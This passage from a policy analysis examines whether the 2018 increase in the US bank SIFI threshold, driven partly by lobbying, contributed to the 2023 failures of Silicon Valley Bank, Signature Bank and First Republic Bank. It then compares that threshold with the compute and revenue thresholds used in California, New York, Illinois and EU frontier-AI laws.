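The table is not a complete survey. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Raising the Bank “SIFI Threshold” Would Make the Financial System Safer* also called for a higher threshold, on the grounds that supervisors would then concentrate on the institutions that posed the greatest threat. (SIFI stands for "systemically important financial institution".) Regulators already applied their strictest liquidity and capital rules starting at $250 billion, so the banks did not invent that figure. Under Tarullo's plan, though, only the toughest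 requirements would have started at $250 billion, and banks between $100 billion and $250 billion would still have had to meet a basic set of section 165 duties. The Act made most of those duties automatic only from $250 billion.

Wilmarth accepted an increase to $100 billion and opposed anything more. In American Banker's *Raising SIFI threshold to $250B ignores lessons of past crises*, he gave three examples from 2008 of troubled firms with between $100 billion and $250 billion in assets. Countrywide, a mortgage lender with $200 billion, avoided collapse only because Bank of America bought it, and its losses later contributed to Bank of America's own need for government support. A rival bought National City, a Cleveland bank with $145 billion, in an emergency sale backed by $7.7 billion in federal capital. GMAC, a car-finance company with $210 billion, received $17.2 billion. In early 2009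 the government promised the 19 largest banks, all with more than $100 billion in assets, any capital they needed to survive. Wilmarth took this as evidence that officials had drawn the line at $100 billion when they had to choose.

An older precedent is Continental Illinois, whose rescue in 1984 gave rise to the phrase "too big to fail". It had about $40 billion in assets. Simon Johnson, an economist at MIT, told the Senate committee in 2015 that this was about 1 percent of US GDP at the time. In 2018, 1 percent of GDP was about $206 billion, so a bank of the same relative size would have fallen below the new threshold for automatic coverage.

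Other evidence favoured the supporters of $250 billion. Regulators identify G-SIBs using a 12-indicator score, and a bank needs more than 130 points to qualify. At the end of 2015, SunTrust and BB&T, with roughly $200 billion in assets each, both scored 14, while Fifth Third scored 11 and Regions 7. Anyone who thinks enhanced supervision exists to stop one bank's failure from spreading through the financial system could reasonably conclude that these banks did not need it. Wilmarth's examples matter more to someone who also wants to prevent expensive rescues, or who expects regional banks to make the same bad loans and fail together. People with no stake in the answer could therefore disagree about $250 billion based on the same figures.

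The Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the cost of bills for the U.S. Congress, took a position between the two. It expected the change to make a large bank's failure slightly more likely and put the extra cost to the FDIC at $28 million over ten years. This is an average over many possible outcomes, most of which involve no large failure. If one such failure cost the FDIC $10 billion, $28 million would correspond to a rise of about 0.3 percentage points in the chance of failure over the decade. The conversion is rough because the office subtracted some of the fees that banks would pay to cover the losses. The estimate also leaves out harm to borrowers, employees and other banks.

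### Telling a correction from an exemption

In 2018, Congress might have corrected the threshold by moving it closer to the size at which banks start to pose the risk the law is about, or it might have exempted particular firms because they asked. As with the supercomputer controls, we can't tell which happened from the fact that firms lobbied. It can help to look at how far the threshold moved compared with what the evidence supported, which firms gained, and what replaced the duties they lost.

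The size of the increase suggests that the threshold was raised partly because of lobbying and partly because it was wrong. The Fed official who knew the rules best supported an increase to $100 billion, as did Wilmarth, a stern critic. Above $100 billion, independent support was weaker and more divided, and the firms asking for relief were larger.

Labonte and Perkins's asset figures for mid-2017 give a rough picture of which banks gained. Four American banks had between $50 billion and $100 billion in assets, for a total of $281 billion. Another eleven had between $100 billion and $250 billion, for a total of about $1.66 trillion, not counting State Street, which remained covered as a G-SIB. So about 86 percent of the American bank assets that lost automatic coverage belonged to banks above Tarullo's suggested threshold of $100 billion. The increase up to that threshold, which had the best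 evidence behind it, accounted for only about 14 percent.

The new threshold did not separate risky banks from safe ones very well either. Northern Trust, with $117 billion in assets and a score of 56, lost automatic supervision, while Capital One, with $334 billion and a score of 20, remained under it. If Congress had been trying to follow the evidence on systemic risk closely, it would probably have added a second test alongside size, as the Fed did in its 2019 rule. The higher threshold also gave existing banks room to grow. EconoFact's *Is Financial Regulation Doing the Right Amount to Prevent Cascading Crises?* (2018) predicted that some would merge into larger banks still below $250 billion.

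The provisions that replaced the lost duties are the best evidence that Congress was attempting a correction, because a simple favour to the banks would not have needed them. For banks above $100 billion, Congress kept the Fed's stress tests and let the Fed bring back other standards. Tarullo had insisted in 2015 that regulators must keep that kind of discretion if Congress changed the threshold.

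Wilmarth doubted that the Fed would use its discretion much. A federal court had recently overturned regulators' decision to designate the insurer MetLife as systemically important, and he expected banks to demand a detailed cost-benefit analysis for every standard the Fed tried to reimpose. He was too pessimistic about the law, since the Fed later applied standards to the whole class of banks by rule. But the standards it chose for most of them were light, so the outcome was closer to what he expected. Congress had put the burden on the Fed to justify stricter rules for mid-sized banks. *Size is Overrated*, a post on the economics blog Money and Banking, proposed instead that a mid-sized bank remain under the stricter rules until it proved that it was safe. This would have freed harmless banks without requiring the Fed to justify supervising the others.

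Section 402 of the same bill looks much more like an exemption granted to firms that asked for it. It let "custody banks", which mainly hold securities for other investors, leave their deposits at central banks out of a capital calculation. The Congressional Budget Office expected three banks to qualify. It also assumed a 50 percent chance that regulators would admit JPMorgan and Citibank, which had $4.4 trillion in assets between them. Both banks were trying to qualify, and The Intercept (2018) attributed this opening to lobbyists who had got the wording changed. Section 402 benefited only the few firms that fitted its definition, whereas the threshold increase applied to every bank of a given size, whether or not it had lobbied.

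Step 1 is therefore too strong. The increase to around $100 billion looks like a correction that banks also wanted. The further increase to $250 billion looks more like a concession to the regional banks, softened by the powers that Congress left with the Fed. This is an inference from the size and pattern of the change, not proof that lobbying caused the further increase. Some senators may have believed that regional banks were safe.

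### Did a low threshold lead to one that was too high?

The $50 billion threshold may have contributed to its own replacement. It imposed fixed costs on some banks without making them much safer, which gave them a reason to organise against it. These banks had branches and borrowers in many states, so they could appeal to many senators. If Congress had set the threshold at $100 billion in 2010, the campaign to raise it might have been weaker.

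The campaign's membership gives this idea only limited support. A $100 billion threshold would have removed the grievance of Comerica, Zions, Discover and CIT, and of smaller banks such as SVB that were still growing towards $50 billion. But the banks that led the public campaign would have had the same reason to lead it. Regions, whose treasurer spoke for the Regional Bank Group, had $120 billion in assets, and M&T and Fifth Third, whose material also went into the hearing record, were both above $100 billion.

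If the original threshold had not been too low, the banks lobbying to raise it would have had a weaker argument and fewer allies. As it was, they could point to a real mistake and quote respected people who agreed. The American Bankers Association's journal reported Frank's remarks the day after he made them, with the word "mistake" in the headline. In 2018 EconoFact mentioned his doubts about $50 billion in its account of a bill that would raise the threshold to twice the figure he had suggested. People can easily mistake agreement that the old threshold was wrong for support for whatever new one is proposed.

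The law also made a small correction difficult. The Fed could not raise the threshold for stress tests, capital planning or liquidity on its own, so even Tarullo's modest change needed an Act of Congress. Once Congress was considering a bill, every bank with between $50 billion and $250 billion in assets had an interest in its contents. Bank sizes have no natural break, so wherever Congress drew the new line, some bank slightly above it could complain of unfair treatment.

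Wilmarth drew the opposite lesson from the history of bank failures, that regulators should "err on the side of over-inclusion" because crises cost so much more than compliance. That is a reasonable way to choose a number if the number will last, but this one lasted eight years. A single case can't show how much of that was because the threshold was too low. Still, a legislator who sets a threshold low for safety should probably expect pressure to raise it, and should decide in advance who can make a small adjustment before the affected firms ask for a large one.

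## Did the higher threshold cause the 2023 bank failures?

The higher threshold probably did not cause the failures by itself. Silicon Valley Bank did lose safeguards after 2018, so step 2 of the argument is right about that bank. But the old rules would have given it only a fraction of the extra cash it needed when depositors rushed to withdraw their money in March 2023. There is better evidence that the change delayed closer supervision of the bank by about three years, while it was growing very fast. Signature Bank and First Republic Bank, which failed in the same spring, had no holding companies, so the $50 billion threshold had never covered them.

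### How Silicon Valley Bank failed

SVB had just over $50 billion in assets at the start of 2018, more than $100 billion in 2020 and more than $200 billion in 2021, according to the *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) by the Office of Inspector General, the Federal Reserve's internal watchdog. The growth came mainly from technology start-ups, which raised large sums from investors while interest rates were low and kept the money at SVB. Many of their accounts were far bigger than the deposit insurance limit, and over 94 percent of the bank's deposits were uninsured at the end of 2022.

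SVB put more of this money into bonds than into loans. Its bond holdings rose from $23 billion in 2018 to $125 billion in 2021. They were mainly US Treasury bonds and government-backed mortgage bonds, which carry almost no risk of default but lose market value when interest rates rise. SVB classified $98 billion of them as "held to maturity", which meant it intended to keep them until they were repaid and did not have to record a fall in their market price as a loss.

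The Fed's main interest rate then rose from 0.25 percent in March 2022 to 4.5 percent in December. SVB expected rates to fall again and removed the hedges that would have protected it. By the end of the year it had unrealised losses of $15.2 billion on its held-to-maturity bonds and $2.5 billion on its available-for-sale bonds, against total equity of $15.5 billion. Investment in start-ups had also slowed, so SVB's customers were drawing down their deposits.

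On 8 March 2023, SVB announced that it had sold $21 billion of bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion and wanted to raise more than $2 billion in new capital. Depositors withdrew about $42 billion the next day and asked for another $100 billion the day after that, together about 85 percent of the bank's deposits. The Federal Reserve's April 2023 review compares the run with the one on Washington Mutual in 2008, when depositors took out $19 billion over 16 days. California's bank regulator closed SVB on 10 March. By May, the FDIC estimated that the failure would cost its insurance fund $16.1 billion.

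### Which safeguards SVB lost, and how

The Fed's document is usually called the Barr review, after Michael Barr, the vice chair who ordered it. The table lists the main differences the Fed found between the old rules and those SVB faced, grouped by cause.

| Safeguard | Under the old rules | What SVB faced | What made the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stress tests run by the company | Twice a year | None after 2018 | The 2018 Act |
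| Stress test run by the Fed | Yearly from 2020 | First test due in 2024 | The Act, then a transition period, then the 2019 rule's two-year cycle |
| Capital plan | From April 2019 | From April 2022 | The 2019 rule, following the Act |
| Internal liquidity stress test | Monthly | Quarterly, from July 2022 | The Act below $100 billion, then a transition period; the 2019 rule set the frequency |
| Resolution plan for the holding company | From July 2019 | None | The Act below $100 billion, the agencies' 2019 rules above it |
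| Liquidity coverage ratio | Full version | None; a 70 percent version due in October 2023 | The agencies' 2019 companion rule, then a transition period |
| Unrealised losses on available-for-sale bonds | Counted in capital from 2021 | Left out of capital | The agencies' 2019 companion rule |
| Supervision by the Fed's large-bank group | From $50 billion | From $100 billion, which SVB passed in 2021 | A Fed decision in July 2018, following the Act |

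The delay to SVB's first stress test by the Fed had several causes. Under the old rules, SVB would have taken the test in 2020. The Act exempted banks below $100 billion, which ruled out 2020 and 2021. SVB's average assets passed $100 billion in June 2021, but the Fed's rules didn't subject a bank to testing until January of the second calendar year after it crossed the threshold, which for SVB was January 2023. The 2019 rule scheduled tests for banks in SVB's category only in even-numbered years, so its first test would have been in 2024, a year after it failed.

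Transition periods are easy to overlook because the size threshold doesn't reflect them. They are reasonable for a bank that grows slowly, since it needs time to hire staff and build systems. But SVB nearly doubled in size during 2021, and it failed before several of the rules for banks above $100 billion applied to it.

The Fed's staff applied the old rules to SVB's actual balance sheet, but they acknowledged that a bank under stricter rules would have behaved differently. SVB would have come under the full liquidity ratio only because it had more than $10 billion in foreign exposure. It might have kept that exposure just under the limit to avoid the rule, or held safer assets to comply with it. The figures below therefore measure how far SVB was from the old standards, not what would have happened under them.

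### Liquidity

SVB would have failed only one of the lost requirements that the Federal Reserve's staff could quantify, the full liquidity coverage ratio. Its ratio would have been below the required 100 percent at the end of every month from March 2022 to February 2023. It would have been about 73 percent in September, 91 percent in December and 83 percent in February. To comply, SVB would have needed roughly $8 billion more in liquid assets in December and $14 billion more in February. The Fed thought these figures were probably too low, because banks normally keep a margin above the minimum.

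An extra $14 billion is a third of what depositors withdrew on 9 March, and a tenth of the $142 billion they withdrew or requested over two days. Even a bank that met the full requirement could not have paid out $142 billion, because the ratio is based on a slower run. A shortfall of $14 billion at a ratio of 83 percent implies that SVB was required to prepare for losing about $80 billion over 30 days. The rule also would not have stopped SVB from buying the bonds that caused its losses. Treasury bonds of any maturity count towards the ratio at their market value, so SVB could have met part of the requirement by buying more of them.

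The stronger argument for the old rule is that it might have prevented the run. If SVB had been required to rebuild its liquid assets in the spring of 2022, when its ratio first slipped, it could have raised capital or sold bonds while its losses were still small. It would not have needed to announce both at once in March 2023. SVB would also have had to publish its ratio every quarter, which might have forced management to act, though a poor figure could also have frightened depositors into leaving sooner.

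The weaker rule that replaced the old one would not have helped, even without its transition period. SVB passed the $50 billion threshold for short-term wholesale funding in December 2022, so it was due to come under the 70 percent version of the ratio in October 2023. The Fed's staff calculated that SVB would have met that version in each of the previous twelve months, so applying it sooner would not have required the bank to change anything.

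Stricter rules might have made the failure less chaotic. The full liquidity rule requires a bank to be able to turn its liquid assets into cash and to test this periodically. In 2022, SVB did not test its ability to borrow from the discount window, the Fed's emergency lending facility, and in March 2023 it did not have the right collateral and arrangements in place. The Barr review concluded that better preparation would probably not have saved the bank but could have made closing it more orderly.

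### Capital, and the losses that neither rule counted

Under the old rule, SVB's unrealised losses on available-for-sale bonds would have reduced its core capital (the shareholders' money that absorbs losses first) by $1.9 billion at the end of 2022. Its core capital ratio, which divides that money by assets weighted for risk, would have fallen from 12.1 percent to 10.4 percent. That was still well above the required 7 percent, which includes a buffer that a bank must keep to pay dividends freely.

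Only about a seventh of SVB's $17.7 billion in unrealised losses was on available-for-sale bonds. The rest was on held-to-maturity bonds, and the old capital rule did not count those losses either. If regulators had counted losses on both kinds of bond, after a similar reduction for tax, SVB's core capital would have been roughly $0.5 billion, or about half a percent of its risk-weighted assets. Such a rule would have exposed the problem, but no American bank was subject to one before or after 2018. The old rule also gave banks a reason to classify more bonds as held to maturity, because falling prices on those bonds would not reduce their capital.

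Even so, the old capital rule might have changed the timing of events. SVB's capital ratio would already have reflected the losses on its available-for-sale bonds, so selling them would not have lowered the ratio on the day of the sale. The ratio would have fallen through 2022 as interest rates rose, and the Federal Reserve suggests that the bank might have responded by raising capital or making different business decisions. That is plausible, but with a ratio of 10.4 percent, the bank would have been under no legal pressure to do either.

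The remaining capital and funding rules on the Fed's list matter less. SVB would have met the supplementary leverage ratio and the net stable funding ratio, which compares a bank's long-term funding with its assets. The agencies had not yet adopted the net stable funding ratio when they changed the categories in 2019, so the Fed's staff had to assume that they would have adopted it with the same coverage as the liquidity ratio.

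### Would a stress test have found the problem?

The Fed's stress tests would probably have missed the risk that rising interest rates posed to SVB. The severely adverse scenarios that the Fed published for 2020, 2021 and 2022 were all deep recessions in which short-term interest rates fell to near zero or stayed there. Treasury bonds and government-backed mortgage bonds tend to gain value when rates fall, so SVB's bonds would have helped it pass. A test in 2020 would also have come too early, because SVB had not yet bought most of the bonds that later lost value.

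Before the Act, the law also required a third, milder scenario. In 2015 the Fed used it to test how banks would handle a rapid rise in both short-term and long-term interest rates. It might have done so again between 2020 and 2022, but there is no way to know, and most forecasters expected rates to stay low for much of that period.

Company-run stress tests had a better chance of exposing SVB's interest-rate risk. The Federal Reserve notes that SVB would have had to design scenarios around its own weaknesses, and its large holdings of long-term bonds were an obvious one. But the same managers would have run the tests, and SVB had been breaching its own limits on long-term interest-rate risk on and off since 2017. In April 2022 it responded to a breach by changing its assumptions about how long depositors would stay, which reduced the measured risk without changing its bond holdings.

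SVB had to run an internal liquidity stress test from July 2022, and it repeatedly failed. Its managers slowly arranged more borrowing capacity, and they also switched to less conservative assumptions. Fed supervisors accepted that the shortfall was an "operational" matter, although it breached the rule. This is the closest thing to a trial of the argument that more tests would have saved SVB. The failed tests were a clear warning eight months before the bank collapsed, and neither the bank nor the Fed did enough about it.

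### Three years with less supervision

Supervision means examining individual banks and making them fix problems. The Fed groups banks by size, and each group has its own examiners and expectations. In July 2018, it raised the minimum size for its large-bank group from $50 billion to $100 billion to match the Act. The Barr review estimates that this delayed the higher expectations for SVB by at least three years.

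During that time SVB was in the group for regional banks, which had between $10 billion and $100 billion in assets. One Fed official told the inspector general that supervision in this group had become more "small bank like" and that a $95 billion bank was treated the same as a $10 billion one. About three examiners worked mainly on SVB, and others joined for particular examinations. Scheduled supervision hours for the bank fell by over 40 percent from 2017 to 2020, while its assets roughly doubled. Examiners rated its liquidity "strong", the top grade, until 2021. One standard measure they used classed SVB's deposits as stable because they were not the kinds that customers usually withdraw quickly, but it did not factor in how large and uninsured the deposits were.

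The higher threshold was only one reason for the drop in attention. In 2020 the Fed paused some examinations because of the pandemic. From 2016 to 2022 its total supervisory staff shrank by 3 percent while the banking industry's assets grew by 37 percent. The Fed had also adopted a planning tool that calculated recommended examination hours from a bank's financial measures, and the recommended hours for SVB were lower in 2020 than in 2019. A threshold of $50 billion would have moved SVB out of this group, but it would not have given the Fed more examiners.

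Crossing the new threshold created further delay. SVB moved to the large-bank group in 2021, but the Fed's San Francisco branch did not finish staffing the new team until August 2022. In November 2021, examiners found six weaknesses in how the bank managed its liquidity. They considered lowering its ratings, but their colleagues in the regional group had given SVB good ratings only months before, and the Fed put off the decision for six months to gather more evidence. It first downgraded SVB in August 2022. Examiners also planned an informal enforcement action, a memorandum of understanding requiring the bank to fix its problems, but SVB failed before they delivered it.

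The threshold also affected how supervisors treated banks below it. The Barr review reports that, given what policymakers had told them, supervisors did not want to seem to impose large-bank standards on a smaller bank. They could still legally have criticised a $90 billion bank for relying on uninsured deposits, since every bank has to manage its risks soundly, but some treated the threshold as a sign of how firm they should be.

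By mid-2022 the Fed no longer lacked information about SVB. In June a Fed surveillance team named SVB's parent among the firms with the highest unrealised losses, and warned that such firms might have to sell bonds at a loss if depositors withdrew their money. In February 2023, Fed staff told the Board of Governors that SVB's unrealised losses had reached 110 percent of its capital the previous autumn. SVB had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks, but its liquidity rating was still satisfactory.

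### The dispute over who was to blame

Nearly everyone agrees that SVB's managers and directors were mainly responsible for its failure. They chose the bonds, removed the hedges and relied on depositors who could all leave at once. Executives' bonuses depended on short-term profits and took no account of risk. For much of 2022 the bank had no chief risk officer. People disagree about why the Fed didn't stop them.

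The Barr review partly blames the 2019 rule and partly blames a change in the Fed's attitude under Randal Quarles, the vice chair for supervision from 2017 to 2021. Staff described pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more proof before criticising them, though no written policy required this. In 2021, for example, staff told SVB to expect a memorandum of understanding about its information technology, then dropped it because they thought policymakers would not support it. The review concluded that these changes played a role, but found it hard to judge how much they affected SVB.

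The inspector general's September 2023 report is narrower. It finds that the Fed's approach did not keep up with SVB's growth, that SVB's move between groups went badly, and that examiners should have looked harder at the effect of rising interest rates. It lists the Act as one of several reasons the approach did not keep up, along with too few hours, inexperienced examiners and the pandemic pause. It does not mention a less assertive attitude under Quarles as a cause.

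Davis Polk, a law firm that advises large banks, compared the two reports in detail and argues that the inspector general's is more reliable, because the Barr review was largely the work of Fed staff assessing their own institution in a hurry. The Federal Reserve (2023) acknowledged in the review's preface that the staff had less than seven weeks and that more time could lead to different conclusions, but none of them had directly supervised SVB. Davis Polk concludes that restoring stricter rules for banks above $100 billion would be a serious mistake, since the inspector general faulted the Act only for a "short period" when SVB was below that size.

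The firm is right about the difference between the reports but understates the importance of that period. It lasted from January 2018 to June 2021, three and a half of the roughly five years the inspector general examined. SVB's assets doubled in that time, and the bank began to buy long-term bonds in large amounts.

After the Barr review came out, Quarles said he had told supervisors to stop spending time on routine administrative matters and to concentrate on important risks such as interest rates and liquidity. He took the 31 findings as proof that they had not listened. There is no public transcript of the meetings, as Davis Polk points out, so outsiders can't check his account. Both accounts could be true, since examiners may have spread their efforts over too many minor findings and also felt unable to press the major ones.

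Some critics think the argument about thresholds overlooks the main causes of the failures. A group of experts led by Sheila Bair, who ran the FDIC during the 2008 crisis, said that SVB had broken "Banking 101" principles and that supervisors should not have needed enhanced standards to notice. This is persuasive about 2022, when the losses were plain to see, but less so about 2019, when the rules affected how many people were supervising the bank. The American Action Forum's *A Mea Culpa from the Fed* objects that the Fed blamed the 2018 reform instead of inflation and its own interest-rate increases. Those increases explain the timing of SVB's failure, but not why it failed when most other banks, which faced the same increases, survived.

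The Fed reopened the question in 2026. Michelle Bowman, then a Fed governor, had called for an outside review in 2023, saying that the internal ones "have not reached entirely consistent conclusions", according to the ABA Banking Journal's *Fed's Bowman seeks third-party review of bank failure response* (2023). After she became vice chair for supervision, the Fed hired the consulting firm Starling Trust Sciences to conduct one. The Federal Reserve's *Independent Review of the 2023 U.S. Bank Failures* cites the earlier review's speed and limited scope as reasons for a new one.

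Bowman announced the initial findings in September 2026. Law360's *Fed 'Risk Aversion' Contributed To SVB's Failure, Report Says* summarizes them as showing that a culture of risk aversion among supervisors and the spreading of decisions across too many people were to blame, "not deregulation". *Regulatory risk aversion contributed to SVB failure* (2026) reports that Bowman said supervisors knew, or should have known, about the risks a year before the collapse.

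These findings reinterpret the existing record by assessing the conclusions of three earlier government reviews, according to *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later* (Campbell, 2026). In a letter on the Senate Banking Committee's website, members of Congress reminded Bowman that she had voted for the looser rules and raised the concern that the new review was meant to shift blame away from those rules. The officials who commissioned the Fed reviews each had a position to defend, because Barr wanted stronger regulation and Bowman had voted to loosen it. The inspector general had less at stake in the rules, so the narrower account in that report probably deserves the most weight.

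### Signature and First Republic

Signature Bank failed on 12 March 2023 with about $110 billion in assets at its last year-end, and First Republic failed on 1 May with $233 billion. Neither bank had a holding company, according to the FDIC's reports on Signature (FDIC 2023) and First Republic and separate reviews by the agency's inspector general. The main duties in section 165 would therefore not have applied to either bank, even with a $50 billion threshold.

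The one exception is the requirement for company-run stress tests, which covered banks as well as holding companies, so the Act freed Signature and First Republic from running them. The agencies' old liquidity and capital rules also covered individual banks, but neither bank reached the $250 billion threshold. Both lent mainly to American property owners and businesses, so they probably fell below the foreign-exposure threshold too.

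Signature had grown from $43 billion in assets in 2017 to $118 billion in 2021. At the end of 2022, 90 percent of its deposits were uninsured, and about a fifth came from cryptocurrency businesses. The FDIC says the root cause of the failure was poor management and the immediate cause was a loss of cash after the collapse of SVB and of Silvergate, another bank with cryptocurrency customers. The FDIC also criticised itself, reporting that since 2020 an average of 40 percent of its large-bank examiner posts in the New York region had been vacant or filled by temporary staff.

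First Republic served wealthy households and held long-term, low-rate mortgages, which lost value for the same reason as SVB's bonds. Its depositors withdrew over $100 billion in the first quarter of 2023. Eleven large banks deposited $30 billion there to restore confidence, but withdrawals increased again in April when First Republic published its results. Its failure cost the insurance fund $15.6 billion, almost as much as SVB's.

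First Republic is a useful comparison because the 2018 change in the Fed's groups did not affect it. The FDIC had a full, dedicated team at the bank, which completed all of its planned reviews, mostly on time. Even so, the team raised the bank's liquidity rating to "strong" in 2021, when three-quarters of its deposits were uninsured. In August 2022 the FDIC learned that First Republic's interest-rate risk was far outside the limits set by the bank's board, but it did not respond urgently. The FDIC's examiners thus made much the same mistake as the Fed's examiners at SVB, so closer attention to SVB from 2018 might have achieved less than the Barr review implies.

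The higher threshold could still have harmed both banks indirectly. Their depositors ran because SVB had failed, so anything that would have saved SVB might have saved them too. The FDIC could not say whether acting earlier on First Republic's own weaknesses would have prevented its failure, but it thought doing so would have made the bank less vulnerable to panic.

### Cause, contributing condition or missed warning

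Step 3 of the argument is that the lost safeguards would have prevented the failures or made them less severe. This claim can mean three things. The higher threshold caused SVB's failure if the bank would have survived under the old rules. It was a contributing condition if it weakened the bank, making failure more likely or more damaging. Or it may have removed a chance to notice the danger in time to deal with it.

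The evidence does not show that the higher threshold was a cause of the failures. Even the Barr review, the most critical official account of the rule changes, says that higher requirements "may not have prevented the firm's failure" (quoted in Reg Report's *Bank's board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB*, 2023). The review adds that separating the causes of a single event is very difficult.

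The changes as a whole plausibly contributed to the 2023 failures. Without them, SVB would have had to hold more liquid assets and report less capital, and both would have encouraged it to act earlier. But those requirements depended on the agencies' own foreign-exposure test, not on the threshold in the Act.

The best-supported argument that the higher threshold contributed to the failures is that it removed a chance for an early warning, but the timing of that warning matters a great deal. In 2020 or 2021, an examiner worried about interest rates could have pressed SVB to buy shorter-term bonds, which would have cost it only some income. By the summer of 2022, the bank already had the losses, and every remedy was expensive or likely to alarm depositors. The warnings that the Fed ignored in 2022 therefore don't prove that earlier ones would have been useless. First Republic's experience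 is a reason to doubt that earlier warnings would have worked, but SVB was growing faster and its weaknesses were easier to see.

This evidence concerns the years when SVB had between $50 billion and $100 billion in assets. If Congress had raised the threshold only to $100 billion, as Tarullo suggested, SVB would still have left the stricter regime in 2018. It would have returned in 2021, and with the same transition period, the Fed would have first run its yearly test on the bank in 2023, with results due a few months after the bank failed. The further increase to $250 billion ended the company-run tests and led to lighter liquidity standards in the bank's last months, but it otherwise made little difference to SVB. Lobbying best explains the increase from $100 billion to $250 billion, but the clearest harm came from the increase to $100 billion, which independent experts had supported.

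## How AI thresholds compare with bank assets

The revenue threshold in American AI laws is much like the bank threshold, but the compute threshold is not. Revenue and bank assets are both sums of money, so growth and inflation push more firms over a fixed threshold every year. A fixed compute threshold also covers more models each year, but it may miss more of the dangerous ones as algorithms improve, so there are good arguments for both raising and lowering it. Step 4 of the argument, that AI thresholds are like the bank threshold in the respects that matter, is therefore only partly right.

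### The thresholds in force

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 use the same two thresholds. A company is a frontier developer if it has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 FLOP. It is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates also had over $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year. The EU AI Act has a lower compute threshold, 10^25 FLOP, and no revenue test.

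| Law | Threshold | What a developer above it must do |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP | Publish a short transparency report with each new frontier model; report critical safety incidents within 15 days; make no misleading statements about catastrophic risk; not retaliate against whistleblowers |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP and $500 million | Also publish and follow a safety framework; publish summaries of its risk assessments; send the state regular summaries of risks from models it uses internally |
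| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 FLOP | Much as in California, but report incidents within 72 hours; no whistleblower rules |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 FLOP and $500 million | Much as in California; also file a disclosure statement every two years and pay a share of the regulator's costs |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 FLOP | Much as in California, but report incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 FLOP and $500 million | Much as in New York, but renew the disclosure statement yearly; also hire an independent auditor every year |
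| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP, unless the developer rebuts the presumption | Assess and reduce serious risks; keep a safety framework; secure the model; report serious incidents |

California's law took effect in January 2026. New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Pozza, Scott and White (2026), in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois's takes effect the same day, but large developers there do not need a framework or an auditor until 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's alert *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

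In California and New York, the revenue threshold also determines which frontier developers can be fined. The California law, in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), allows the attorney general to seek civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but only from large frontier developers. The amended text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also limits penalties to large frontier developers, with maximums of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A smaller frontier developer that failed to report an incident would be breaking the law, but neither state could fine it under these provisions.

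Each large developer also sets its own thresholds. Its framework must explain how it decides whether a model has capabilities that could cause a catastrophe, and what it does if the model has them. In California, the developer can change these internal thresholds if it publishes the new framework and a justification within 30 days. A bank cannot change its own liquidity requirement this way. Anyone worried that AI thresholds will drift upwards should probably watch the companies' frameworks as well as the figures in the statutes.

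*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* describes the EU's compute threshold as sufficient but not necessary for a model to be classed as posing systemic risk, because the European Commission can also designate models below it. A developer whose model is above the threshold can try to show that it is less capable than the most advanced models. The American laws have neither provision. They cover any model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP and none trained with less, however dangerous or harmless the model is. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that the EU regime covers more models, more kinds of risk and more kinds of harm than any American state law.

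### More models above the threshold every year

No model had reached 10^26 FLOP when President Biden first used the figure in an executive order in October 2023. xAI's Grok 3 became the first in February 2025, according to *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, an August 2026 commentary from the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank. The commentary cites Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI development, which projects roughly 30 notable models above the threshold by 2027. Epoch AI expects more than 200 by 2030 and warns that the threshold could become difficult to use within a few years.

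The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP will cover more models sooner. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) uses Epoch AI's data to model how future releases will be spread across amounts of training compute, then counts those above each threshold. It forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the EU threshold by the end of 2028.

These counts of AI models are less exact than counts of banks. Banks report their assets to regulators every quarter, and anyone can look them up. Many AI developers do not publish their training compute. Epoch AI also includes only "notable" models, those that are state of the art, highly cited or historically significant, so the true totals may be higher. To find models above 10^25 FLOP, it searched public leaderboards for any that scored at least as well as the weakest models known to have passed that figure, then examined those more closely.

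The Center for Data Innovation argues that a threshold meant for a handful of systems will soon cover a couple of hundred, and that many of the developers affected will pose no catastrophic risk. This concern is reasonable for the EU's threshold, but it applies less to the American laws, because they regulate developers, and one developer can release many models. If 20 companies each trained ten models above 10^26 FLOP, 200 models would exceed the threshold, but at most 20 companies would have to write a framework. Any of them with less than $500 million in revenue would have only the lighter duties. In banking, by contrast, each additional bank that reached $50 billion in assets had to follow the full set of rules.

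### Equal capability with less compute

Suppose the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls threefold a year. A level that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take 3.3 × 10^25 in a year and about 1.1 × 10^25 in two years. By then a developer could match today's frontier model while staying well below the American threshold and only just above the European one.

The assumed rate is realistic. Longterm Wiki, an online reference work, cites an Epoch AI estimate that algorithmic efficiency doubles every six to 12 months, so the compute needed for the same performance falls by a factor of two to four each year.

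| Yearly fall in the compute needed | What a 10^26 FLOP result takes after two years | Time until 10^25 FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 2.5 × 10^25 | 3.3 years |
| Threefold | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.1 years |
| Fourfold | 6.3 × 10^24 | 1.7 years |

The 10^26 figure is now more than three years old. At the middle rate, a developer at the end of 2026 would need only about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a third of the EU's threshold, to match what 10^26 FLOP would have achieved in October 2023. This figure is rough, because efficiency estimates usually rest on general measures of performance. The compute needed for a particular dangerous ability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, might fall at a different rate.

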